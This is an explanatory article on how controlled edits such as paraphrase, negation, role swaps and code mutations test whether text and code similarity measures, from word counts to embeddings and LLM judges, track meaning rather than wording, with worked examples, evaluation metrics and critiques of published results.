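# Testing what a text or code similarity measure captures with controlled edits: paraphrase, negation and substitution

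## What similarity measures compute and how edit tests examine them

A similarity measure takes two texts, or two computer programs, and returns a number for how alike they are. Search engines use such numbers to rank documents against a query, and researchers use them to group documents by theme or to grade a machine's answer against a reference answer. Since 2012, natural language processing has had a standard task for developing these measures, called semantic textual similarity (STS). People rate how close pairs of sentences are in meaning, and researchers check how well a measure's scores follow the ratings. They usually use the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is often reported on a scale where 100 means that the measure puts the pairs in exactly the same order as people do.

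A measure that only counts shared words will often agree with human raters, because sentences that mean the same usually share words. A good correlation with human ratings therefore doesn't show that a measure captures meaning. Edit tests separate meaning from wording. A researcher changes a sentence in one known way, scores the original against the edited version, and checks whether the score depends on the meaning or the wording. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for making such changes automatically, uses the example "The snake bites the tiger". Swapping the two animals reverses the event but keeps every word, while the paraphrase "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" changes almost every word but keeps the event the same.

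### The families of measure

The oldest measures count words. Token Jaccard divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both together, giving a value between 0 and 1. BLEU, designed for grading machine translation, counts how many sequences of one, two, three and four words in one text also occur in the other, combines the four proportions and penalises texts that are too short. Both scores can be checked by hand, but they treat "serpent" and "snake" as unrelated words. Yamshchikov, Shibaev and colleagues (2020), in *Style-transfer and Paraphrase*, had people rate 14,000 sentence pairs from 1 to 5. Pairs from one paraphrase collection and pairs of verses from different English Bibles received similar average ratings, 3.6 and 3.54, but their average BLEU scores were 0.01 and 0.28.

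To compare texts with sentence embeddings, a neural network reads each text separately and turns it into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more that can be treated as an arrow in space. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between two arrows *u* and *v*, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) calls cosine the de facto standard for text similarity and notes that it depends only on the angle. Much of the method's success comes from its speed. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) cut the search for the closest pair among 10,000 sentences from 65 hours to about five seconds, because its network reads each sentence once instead of reading every pair. The drawback is that the network computes each embedding without seeing the sentence it will be compared with.

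BERTScore (2019) computes an embedding for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the context of its sentence. It matches each token to the most similar token in the other text by cosine similarity, averages these similarities over each text, and combines the two averages. A match between "serpent" and "snake" can therefore raise the score, whereas Jaccard counts only exact matches.

Natural language inference (NLI) models decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A researcher can turn such a model into a similarity measure by using the probability of entailment as the score. "The snake bites the tiger" entails "The snake bites an animal", but the reverse does not hold, so a test for sameness of meaning has to run the model in both directions. Li and colleagues use an NLI model as a checker, and keep an edited sentence only if the model predicts a contradiction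 with more than 90% confidence.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate how similar two texts are. It reads both texts together, and the prompt can spell out what should count as similar, so the prompt is part of the measure. *C-STS* (Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models this way, using three levels of instruction, from none to a long set of guidelines, each with zero, two or four worked examples. Researchers apply much the same families of measures to program code, and *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) adds measures that take a program's structure into account.

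### Why a test needs both halves

Every edit test has an original text (the anchor), an edited version, and a prediction about the similarity score. The score should not change after a paraphrase or other meaning-preserving edit (invariance), and it should fall after a meaning-changing edit (sensitivity). The hardest meaning-changing edits produce a foil, a text close to the anchor in wording but different in meaning.

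Neither invariance tests nor sensitivity tests are enough on their own. A measure that returns 0.9 for any two texts passes every invariance test, because paraphrasing can't change its score. A measure that returns 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise passes every sensitivity test, because any edit drops the score to 0, but it fails on every paraphrase for the same reason.

Real measures can resemble either extreme. A score that mostly reflects topic will behave much like the constant, because a sentence about snakes and tigers is still about snakes and tigers after nearly any edit. A strict word counter will behave like the string matcher when the paraphrases are loose enough. A high pass rate on invariance may therefore come from a good measure or from one that is insensitive to most edits, and the pass rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

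A test can check both whether a measure tolerates rewording and whether it detects a change in meaning by requiring the anchor text to score higher against its paraphrase than against a foil, an edited version with a different meaning. A measure that gives every pair the same score fails because the two scores tie, and one that only detects identical strings fails because it gives 0 to both. Triplet accuracy is the share of cases in which the paraphrase scores higher, and researchers also report related figures such as AUROC and margin. *SAGE* (2025), a benchmark of semantic understanding, includes a test with a longer ordering. A document should be most similar to a copy with superficial changes, such as altered characters, then to its summary, and least similar to versions with meaning-changing edits. One of those edits shuffles all the words at random, which destroys the grammar as well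 as the meaning, so a measure could lower its score because of the grammar alone.

### Counting words in the snake and tiger sentences

Token Jaccard is simple enough to work through. The anchor, "The snake bites the tiger", has four distinct words: *the*, *snake*, *bites*, *tiger*.

| Edited version | Same meaning as the anchor? | Shared words / all distinct words | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role swap: "The tiger bites the snake" | No | 4 / 4 | 1.00 |
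| Negation: "The snake does not bite the tiger" | No | 3 / 7 | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase: "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" | Yes | 1 / 10 | 0.10 |

Jaccard similarity ranks the paraphrase lowest and gives the role swap the same score as an exact copy. A measure that tracked meaning would rank the paraphrase highest.

Some of the error arises because "bite" and "bites" count as different words. Reducing every word to its dictionary form, or lemma, raises the negation to 4 out of 6 (0.67) and the paraphrase to 2 out of 8 (0.25), so the negation still wrongly scores higher. Also treating "serpent" as "snake" and removing small grammatical words such as *the* and *by* raises the paraphrase to 1.00, level with the role swap. A better dictionary cannot break that tie, because the role swap contains exactly the anchor's words, and any score computed from the set of words alone must treat it as identical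 to the anchor. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (Albayrakoglu, 2026) builds a measure on sets of lemmas and acknowledges that shared words are neither necessary nor sufficient for shared meaning.

The missing information is word order, which BLEU takes into account to some extent. But three of the four adjacent word pairs in the role swap ("the tiger", "bites the", "the snake") also occur in the anchor. A version of BLEU that counts single words and pairs gives the role swap 0.87, the negation 0.44 and the paraphrase 0, the same wrong ranking as before. The standard version, which counts sequences of up to four words, gives all three sentences 0 unless one adds a correction for short texts, because none of them shares a three-word sequence with the anchor.

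The result also depends on which sentence is the anchor. If the anchor is the passive sentence about the serpent, Jaccard gives 0.10 both to "The snake bites the tiger" and to the role swap, so the foil no longer scores higher than the sentence with the same meaning. A foil misleads a word-counting measure only when the anchor is the sentence the researcher edited to make the foil.

### Similar in what respect?

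These tests assume that "similar" means "says the same thing", but the word can mean other things. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an imposter, a quack" in his 1970 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", and *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) sets out the argument. Any two things share endlessly many properties and differ in endlessly many others, so calling them similar is almost uninformative unless one specifies in what respect. If Mary says that John is like Bill, a listener may have no idea what she means until she mentions that both are keen chess players. Context also changes people's judgments. In one experiment the paper describes, people rated a snake and a raccoon as much more alike when the context was pets than when they had no context.

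People often agree about how similar two things are without being told in what respect to compare them. *Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* (2013) cites agreement of 73% to 89% between people scoring pairs of words. A critic can answer that this agreement arises because participants and experimenters tacitly settle on the same respect. Medin and colleagues take a middle position. They think Goodman is right that similarity depends on the respects in which things are compared, but argue that the act of comparing two things fixes those respects in systematic ways, which leaves similarity usable as a concept.

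The same difficulty affects the sentence ratings that STS is based on. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that the task may be "inherently ill-defined". They model an annotator's overall rating as a weighted sum, *w*₁·sim₁ + *w*₂·sim₂ + …, where sim₁ is the similarity of the two sentences in one aspect, *c*₁, sim₂ is their similarity in another, *c*₂, and so on, and the weights add up to 1. Each annotator uses different weights, and nobody records them. Deshpande and colleagues therefore propose naming the aspect to be compared. For example, "A large green ball was bouncing on the street" and "I bought a small green avocado" are similar in the color of the object but not in its size.

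The conditional dataset contains 18,908 ratings, and measures that did well on ordinary STS did poorly on it. SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model, reached a correlation of 88.09 on ordinary STS but 47.5 here, even after training on the new task. GPT-4 reached 43.6. *PoLi-RL* (2025) trained a model specially for the task and reached only 48.18, about four points ahead of GPT-4o and five ahead of DeepSeek-R1. Faulty labels may account for a good part of the shortfall. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) attributes the low scores to the quality of the dataset, and reports a correlation of 73.9 for a model trained after LLMs had corrected the conditions and ratings.

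For edit tests, the respects that matter most are truth conditions, topic and relatedness. Two sentences have the same truth conditions if they are true in exactly the same situations, as the snake sentence and its serpent paraphrase are. The role swap has different truth conditions from the anchor but the same topic, an encounter between a snake and a tiger. Relatedness is looser still and covers any strong association. Budanitsky and Hirst, whom *Automatic extraction of paraphrastic phrases from medium size corpora* quotes, give the examples of wheels and cars, and penguins and Antarctica. Wheels are not similar to cars, but the two words often appear together.

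The kind of similarity a measure should capture depends on its use. A high score for the role-swapped version is correct when someone is searching for accounts of snakes fighting tigers, but wrong when someone is checking whether a summary is faithful to its source. People use embeddings for both purposes. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), embedding similarity is used in seven of the eight task types in MTEB, a widely used benchmark for embedding models, and also to check whether answers from language models are correct. The paper criticizes the usual definition of textual similarity for relying mainly on topic and leaving out negation. Most edit tests judge measures by truth conditions, so a measure that fails one may still be a good guide to topic.

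Psychologists faced a related problem in testing character and ability. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test loses its validity if it correlates too highly with tests of something it should differ from. Evidence that it does not is called evidence of discriminant validity. For a measure of meaning, the first possibility to rule out is that it captures only lexical overlap. Edit tests check this by keeping overlap high while the meaning changes, or low while the meaning stays the same.

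Text length is another possible explanation for similarity scores. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) addresses studies that use average cosine to judge whether a body of writing is becoming more uniform. It recommends running a placebo test to show how much of the trend would arise from length alone, and reporting the result beside the main estimate.

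### CheckList and the origins of the method

*COSTRA 1.0* (2019) is a collection of sentences with rewritten versions. Using LASER embeddings, sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.902 with versions of opposite meaning, but only 0.827 with paraphrases. Averaged over the types of rewriting, the cosine scores also correlated at 0.934 with character-by-character similarity, a clear failure of discriminant validity.

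A year later, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its general form in a framework called CheckList. The framework is based on metamorphic testing from software engineering, where testers often don't know a program's correct output but do know how it should change when the input changes. For example, a search with a stricter filter should never return more results. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect a model's answer, and a directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Neither needs a human label for the original text, so testers can run both on any unlabelled collection. A third type, the minimum functionality test, is a set of simple labelled examples that target one ability.

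They also tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to decide whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates, a task close to measuring similarity. Both models were right on about 91% of ordinary test pairs. RoBERTa never failed on simple negation, always separating questions like "How can I become a biased person?" from the version that asks about "a person who is not biased". But it also separated "a positive person" from "a person who is not negative", which should count as duplicates, and it failed on 88.6% of pairs of that type. That pattern fits a model reacting to the word "not" much better than one that works out what the negation does to the sentence. Testing only whether the model was sensitive to negation would not have exposed this problem.

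The models failed even more often on pairs that test who does what to whom. RoBERTa failed on 98.6% of the pairs in which an active question and its passive form have the same meaning ("Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?"), and on every pair in which the passive form reverses the roles. BERT failed on 65.8% and 97.4% of these pairs, respectively.

These 2020 results are for models that give a yes-or-no answer instead of a graded score, and they are weak evidence about current systems. Researchers still use the test design. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's methods of altering inputs for testing LLMs, and *Semantic-KG* (2025) generates altered statements in four subject areas from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. On these statements, the advantage of LLMs over older measures depended on the type of edit. Both had notable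 weaknesses, particularly when an edit changed the relationship between two entities, and a measure that did well in one subject area did not necessarily do well in another.

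## How scores become a verdict: order, range and thresholds

What a similarity score means depends on the scores the same measure gives other pairs. In *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025) found that the sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 gave sentences and their negations an average cosine similarity of 0.88. Unrelated sentences averaged 0.03 on this encoder, so 0.88 is close to the top of its range. On BERTScore, unrelated sentences averaged 0.82, so a pair scoring 0.88 would be only a third of the way from unrelated to identical, which scores 1.

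Encoders differ just as widely from one another. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) measured the average cosine between random sentence pairs for 19 models and got 0.016 for all-mpnet-base, 0.696 for E5-large and 0.996 for GPT-2. GPT-2 is a language model that was not trained to compare sentences. One of its 768 coordinates holds 41% of the variance in its embeddings, so nearly all the embeddings point the same way. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy.

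An encoder can order text pairs well even if it gives unrelated text high scores, which mislead anyone who reads them directly. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs from a standard STS benchmark, with the human ratings rescaled to 0–1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 on one encoder and 0.189 on another. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or above, while all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 17.5% of them that high and e5-base scored 82.6%. Yet e5-base ordered the pairs best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.864, and all-mpnet-base-v2 ordered them worst, with 0.813.

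### Triplet accuracy, AUROC and margin

Let s(x, y) be the score a measure gives to texts x and y. There are *n* test items, and item *i* has an anchor aᵢ, a paraphrase pᵢ and a foil fᵢ. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

Triplet accuracy = (1/n) · Σ [s(aᵢ, pᵢ) > s(aᵢ, fᵢ)]

Suppose a measure gives these scores to three invented items:

| Item | Anchor and paraphrase | Anchor and foil |
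|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The paraphrase scores higher than the foil in all three triplets, so triplet accuracy is 1. It would still be 1 if every gap shrank to 0.001. Triplet accuracy is also computed within each item, so it doesn't reflect that item A's foil scores higher than item B's paraphrase.

AUROC compares each of the *m* same-meaning scores s⁺ with each of the *k* different-meaning scores s⁻ and counts a tie as half a win.

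AUROC = (1/mk) · ΣΣ ([s⁺ > s⁻] + ½[s⁺ = s⁻])

In the example, the paraphrase scores higher in six of the nine comparisons, so AUROC is 0.67. The best single threshold classifies only four of the six pairs correctly.

AUROC also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If every paraphrase scored 0.981 and every foil 0.980, AUROC would be 1, but it would not show that the threshold has to lie between those two numbers. The result depends on which pairs the researcher counts as different, too. Adding three unrelated pairs that score 0.05 to the earlier example creates nine more comparisons in which the paraphrase scores higher. This raises AUROC from 6/9 to 15/18, or 0.83, although the measure is no better at rejecting foils.

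The margin puts the size of the drop back in. If u is a text unrelated to the anchor,

margin = (s(a, a) − s(a, f)) / (s(a, a) − s(a, u))

The margin is the drop in score from an identical pair to a foil, divided by the drop from an identical pair to unrelated texts. Suppose two measures both score an identical pair 1.00 and a foil 0.90. If unrelated texts score 0.00 on the first measure and 0.80 on the second, the margins are 0.10 and 0.50, so the same 0.90 reflects a much stronger reaction to the edit on the second measure. The formula comes from *LEXFLIP* (Baral, 2026), where seven embedding and BERTScore measures always scored an identical pair above an edited one but had margins of only 0.022 to 0.039.

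The margin leaves out the paraphrase, so a measure that only detects identical strings has a perfect margin of 1. A simple safeguard is to calculate the same fraction for the paraphrase and check that it is smaller.

### A test of 18 measures on text and code

Nikiema and colleagues compared 18 measures, including word counters, embedding models for text and for code, measures of program structure, and LLM judges. Their main results cover 12 measures for text and 7 for code.

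For text, the researchers started with 2,299 short descriptions of programming tasks from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A tool called NL-Augmenter edited each one in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, inserting or removing a negation, replacing words with antonyms, reordering the words, and translating the text into French. Descriptions of different tasks served as unrelated pairs. The researchers kept the 1,563 descriptions for which every edit worked. People then rated a sample of 163 pairs per category from 0 to 4, but the paper gives neither their average ratings nor how often they agreed, so readers can't tell how many of the synonym pairs kept their meaning.

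The checks on code are stronger because programs can be run. In 561 pairs, one program was a copy of the other with renamed variables, new formatting or added code that has no effect, and the team ran test cases to confirm that both behaved alike. In another 561 pairs, they mutated the program, for example by changing + to − or > to ≤, and ran the tests to confirm that its behaviour had changed. They also included 561 pairs of solutions to different problems, 1,091 pairs that solve the same task in two programming languages, and 342 pairs that solve the same problem, one with simple control flow and the other with complicated control flow.

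These are the average scores for some of the text measures. TF-IDF compares texts by their shared words and gives rare words more weight.

| Measure | Synonyms | French translation | Negation | Antonyms | Shuffled words | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| BLEU | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
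| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (judge) | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

Nine of the ten text measures that are not LLM judges gave negated sentences a higher average score than sentences with synonyms. The exception, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, scored the synonyms higher by 0.01. If an identical pair scores 1, negation lowers the score by 0.28 of the range on BERTScore and 0.12 on all-mpnet-base-v2, even though BERTScore's raw score for negation is higher (0.95 against 0.88). Neither measure passes, because synonyms lower the score more, by 0.44 of the range on BERTScore and 0.18 on all-mpnet-base-v2. Only the two LLM judges put a wide gap between the same-meaning pairs and all the others.

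The code results are less favourable to the judges. AST similarity compares programs as syntax trees, and CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are language models pre-trained on code.

| Measure | Renamed or reformatted | Same task, other language | Same problem, more complex | Mutated | Different problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST similarity | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| CodeBERT | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
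| GraphCodeBERT | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI embedding | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (judge) | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |

The judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both gave 0.00 to solutions of different problems. But GPT-4o scored mutated programs, which behave differently, the same as correct solutions of differing complexity, and DeepSeek-V3 scored the mutated programs higher. Nikiema and colleagues call these middling scores "appropriate uncertainty", which is generous because they set 0.3 as the highest acceptable score for programs that behave differently.

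### Problems in the published results

The paper's summary columns are misleading because they are headed "Acc." for text and "F1" for code but contain the average of the scores in each row. The one exception is a code row that matches no obvious formula. A measure can therefore do well by giving everything a high score. CodeBERT has the best "F1" at 0.99, although it can hardly tell any of the categories apart, and BERTScore has the best "Acc." at 0.90, while GPT-4o has 0.37. The 99.9% figure for CodeBERT's false positives is also doubtful, because Nikiema and colleagues do not state the threshold behind it and it matches the model's average cosine of 0.999 for mutated programs.

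The description of the data defines word reordering as preserving meaning, but the results treat it as changing meaning. The label matters because TF-IDF gives shuffled sentences a perfect 1.00 and GPT-4o gives them 0.07, so under either label one measure looks excellent and the other very poor. Category numbers also change between sections, so edits can be reliably identified only by name.

A comparison of prompts contains a similar slip. It reports that GPT-4o's scores for different-meaning text averaged 0.19 under a simple prompt and 0.27 when the prompt included worked examples, which suggests that the simple prompt separates meanings better. But the 0.19 includes the unrelated pairs, which scored 0.00, and the 0.27 leaves them out. Without them, the simple prompt averages 0.25. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised the scores of different-meaning pairs, but it raised those of same-meaning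 pairs more. The gap between the lowest same-meaning average and the highest different-meaning average was 0.55, compared with 0.41 under the simple prompt. Judging these two prompts only by their different-meaning scores would therefore lead a researcher to choose the simple prompt, which separates the two groups less well.

### Newer LLM judges

*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, alongside six newer judges, including three GPT-5.6 models, Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each judge compared two copies of a Wikipedia passage, one with a single altered sentence, and rated their similarity from 0 to 100. All seven lowered the score most for a negation, less for a replaced name, and least for swapping "and" with "or".

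The models agreed on the order of the edits but not on the scale. A single sentence and its negation averaged 18 on GPT-4o and Gemma 4 and 52 on GPT-5.6 Sol. In longer passages, the gap between the mildest and the harshest edit was 37 points on GPT-4o and only 5 or 6 on the GPT-5.6 models. The test included no paraphrases, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would score a reworded sentence above or below 52, and they don't establish that the newer models are worse judges. Scores also depended on the prompt. When Aksoy and colleagues removed the description of the score bands, Gemma's average for negated passages rose from 81 to 91, and a rubric adapted from STS lowered it to 64, but the order of the three edits stayed the same.

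For code, the closest recent evidence comes from program summarization. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) checked whether a model's summary of a program changes when a mutation changes the program's behaviour. The detection rate was 49.3% for GPT-4 and 85.3% for GPT-5.2. Because the task was summarization, these results don't show how GPT-5.2 would rate the similarity of the mutated pairs above.

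### Cosine and Euclidean distance

Nikiema and colleagues also compared the same embeddings using other formulas. They report that Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the tips of two arrows, improves CodeBERT by 24% to 66% over cosine. These percentages are falls in the scores of programs that behave differently. The scores of programs that behave alike fell as well:

| Category | Cosine | Euclidean score | Fall |
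|---|---|---|---|
| Mutated (different behaviour) | 0.999 | 0.758 | 24% |
| Renamed or reformatted (same behaviour) | 0.998 | 0.688 | 31% |
| Same task, other language | 0.992 | 0.595 | 40% |
| Different problem | 0.966 | 0.331 | 66% |

The four categories are in the same order under both formulas, and mutated programs still score highest. GraphCodeBERT also gives the same order under both. By this calculation, halving every cosine would count as a 50% improvement.

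For embeddings of length 1 the order of pairs can't change. Expanding the squared distance between *u* and *v*, whose lengths are both 1, gives

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v) = 1 + 1 − 2 cos θ = 2(1 − cos θ)

A pair with a higher cosine always has a smaller distance. Triplet accuracy and AUROC are therefore identical with either formula, and a nearest-neighbour search returns the same list, as Bouhsine (2026) proves in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*. The spacing between scores does change. Cosines of 0.999 and 0.966 differ by 0.033, but the corresponding distances, 0.045 and 0.261, differ by 0.216, because the square root stretches differences between cosines near 1.

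CodeBERT's embeddings need not have length 1, and differences in length could change the order of some pairs. Nikiema and colleagues think length explains the gain, since cosine discards it. But the dot product also keeps length, and in their results it matches cosine to three decimals in every category, as it would if the embeddings had length 1. For text, their best alternative to cosine lowered scores by 20% to 25%, but they report this only for negated, antonym and shuffled pairs, so readers can't tell whether scores for synonym pairs fell too.

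Stretching the range of scores also inflates the margin. If an identical pair scores 1 and the different-problem pairs count as unrelated, CodeBERT's margin for mutated programs rises from 0.03 with cosine to 0.36 with Euclidean distance. The same fraction for renamed programs rises from 0.06 to 0.47, so comparing the two fractions still reveals the failure.

Other formulas can do better than cosine by ranking pairs in a different order. Parupudi tried 19 formulas on 19 encoders and seven datasets. Euclidean distance never beat cosine on average, but formulas that compare the rank order of the coordinates, or add up absolute differences, helped on the nine encoders with strong anisotropy. The best alternative raised the Spearman correlation by an average of 0.055 on those nine and 0.001 on the other ten. Removing the ten dominant directions from the nine encoders' embeddings erased 87% of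 that advantage and raised cosine's correlation from 0.324 to 0.417, which suggests those directions were the cause. CodeBERT might benefit in the same way, since its cosine for unrelated programs is 0.966, but Parupudi tested only text.

### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Nikiema and colleagues also cite a theoretical reason to distrust cosine. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied the simple linear models behind many recommender systems. These models learn an embedding for each user and item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. Multiplying one coordinate of all the item embeddings by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of all the user embeddings by 10 leaves every prediction the same but changes the cosines between items. Items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying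 their first coordinate by 10 moves them to (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98, while multiplying the second coordinate instead gives −0.98.

Whether training leaves this freedom depends on regularisation, a penalty that keeps the learned numbers small. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item matrices, any such stretch is an equally good solution and the cosines are arbitrary. One such solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues don't settle whether these unique cosines are the most meaningful. Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar problems. They advise training with cosine or normalising before or during training. Switching to Euclidean distance would not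 solve the problem, because stretching the second coordinate moves the two example items from 2 apart to 20 apart.

In a direct reply, Bouhsine accepts the mathematics but blames the mismatch between training with dot products and comparing with cosine. He argues that if training keeps every embedding at length 1, as it does for many modern sentence encoders, a stretch is ruled out because it would change the lengths. Normalising only after training does not fix the problem. His proof needs one more condition, that the embeddings are varied enough. For example, a stretch can move items at (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) to (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5), which keeps their lengths at 1 but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. This cannot happen in a large and varied collection.

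The reply makes a good case that cosine similarity is well defined for encoders trained with it, but it doesn't show that cosine similarity reflects similarity in meaning. For example, all-mpnet-base-v2 was trained with a cosine objective, yet it scores negated sentences as more similar to the originals than sentences with synonyms.

### Choosing a threshold

Many applications need to turn a similarity score into a yes or no. A cache, for example, reuses a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. Tacheny found that a threshold of 0.8 on raw cosine gave a precision (the share of accepted pairs that people also rated at 0.8 or above) of 29.0% on one encoder and 73.4% on another. To correct this, he uses 5,749 rated pairs to fit, for each encoder, an increasing function that converts cosine into the human rating scale. The simplest is the S-shaped curve g(s) = 1/(1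 + e^−(as+b)), where *a* and *b* are fitted. On new pairs, a threshold of 0.8 then gave a precision between 78.9% and 85.9% on all six encoders with each of the three types of function he used.

This calibration uses a strictly increasing function, which cannot change the order of any two pairs, so triplet accuracy and AUROC stay the same. An encoder that scores a negation higher than a paraphrase will still do so afterwards. The calibrated values also depend on the ratings used to fit them. On two datasets where people had rated relatedness instead of similarity, the calibrated scores were too low, although the encoders still agreed with one another much better than before.

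The same threshold can also give different results with different LLM judges. Aksoy and colleagues paired passages of 15 to 19 sentences with copies in which one sentence was negated. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of these pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored 16% that high. A duplicate filter set at 90 would therefore merge nearly all of the pairs with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and few with GPT-4o.

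Setting a separate threshold for each model does not help if the score tracks the wrong property. Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026), in *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, set separate thresholds for eight embedding models to find functions that one device could reuse from another. They checked by hand 40 pairs that cleared the threshold but used no hardware in common. None could be reused without changes, although 12 scored 0.90 or higher. One pair, from a microwave oven and a heating system, scored 0.962. Their system therefore runs more checks after scoring similarity, including whether the two functions use the same hardware components.

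## Separating a change of meaning from a change of wording

Many edit tests don't show whether a measure tracks meaning or wording, because people write reversals that keep most of the anchor's words, while their faithful restatements can replace nearly all of them, as in the snake and tiger sentences. Frias (2026) found in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that natural reversals in a set of short technical sentences had a token Jaccard of about 0.72 with their anchors, while full restatements had about 0.06.

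Some tests compare sentence pairs that share most of their words but have opposite meanings with pairs that share few words but agree in meaning. The two groups then differ in both meaning and shared wording. If the pairs with opposite meanings score higher, the measure may not detect the reversal, or it may detect it but give more weight to shared words. The unwanted difference in wording is called a confound.

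### The naive comparison in an additive model

To see how large the distortion can be, suppose a measure starts from a base score, adds *d* if the two texts have the same meaning, and adds *l* if their wording is close.

score = base + d · [same meaning] + l · [close wording]

Square brackets again equal 1 when the statement inside them is true and 0 when it is false. With a base of 0.60, *d* = 0.05 and *l* = 0.20, the four kinds of pair score as follows.

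| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Opposite meaning | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The naive test subtracts the score of a close reversal from that of a distant agreement.

(base + d) − (base + l) = d − l = 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15

The measure responds to meaning, since within each column of the table the pair with the same meaning scores 0.05 higher. It looks inverted only when pairs from different columns are compared, such as the reversal (0.80) and the faithful restatement (0.65).

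Real scores vary around these values. If the scores in each cell are normally distributed with standard deviation σ = 0.05, the AUROC (the probability that a same-meaning pair scores higher than a different-meaning pair) for the naive comparison is Φ((d − l)/(σ√2)) = Φ(−2.12), or 0.02, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Within either column, the AUROC is Φ(d/(σ√2)) = Φ(0.71), or 0.76. The same measure therefore ranks pairs in almost entirely the wrong order in one design and moderately well in the other.

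The confound can also make a measure look better than it is. In a collection where the same-meaning pairs share many words and the different-meaning pairs share few, the contrast equals *d* + *l*. A measure with *d* = 0, which does not respond to meaning, would reach an AUROC of 0.998 on that collection.

Overlap is a matter of degree, so replacing *l* with a weight *w* times the overlap is more realistic. The naive contrast becomes *d* minus *w* times the difference in overlap between the reversal and the restatement. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, ran the naive comparison on two collections with very different overlap gaps. In the first, the foils had an average overlap with the anchor of 0.99 and the paraphrases 0.49, and the measures clearly preferred the foils. In the second, the averages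 were 0.94 and 0.84, and the measures tended to slightly prefer the paraphrases. The model predicts this pattern, although the collections also differed in other ways. For example, the foils in the first came from randomly shuffling the nouns in a sentence, which often produced nonsense.

### The 2 × 2 design

A researcher needs all four kinds of pair to separate *d* from *l*, and it helps if they share an anchor. Here is an invented set for the anchor "Keep the garden gate closed after dark".

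| Edited version | Meaning | Wording | Jaccard with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep the garden gate shut after dark" | Same | Close | 0.75 |
| "Keep the garden gate open after dark" | Opposite | Close | 0.75 |
| "Nobody should leave that gate open overnight" | Same | Distant | 0.08 |
| "Everyone should leave that gate open overnight" | Opposite | Distant | 0.08 |

The naive test uses only the second and third rows. The balanced test compares the first row with the second and the third with the fourth. The two rows in each comparison have equal overlap, so *l* cancels out. Every row has the same anchor, so the anchor's topic and length also cancel out.
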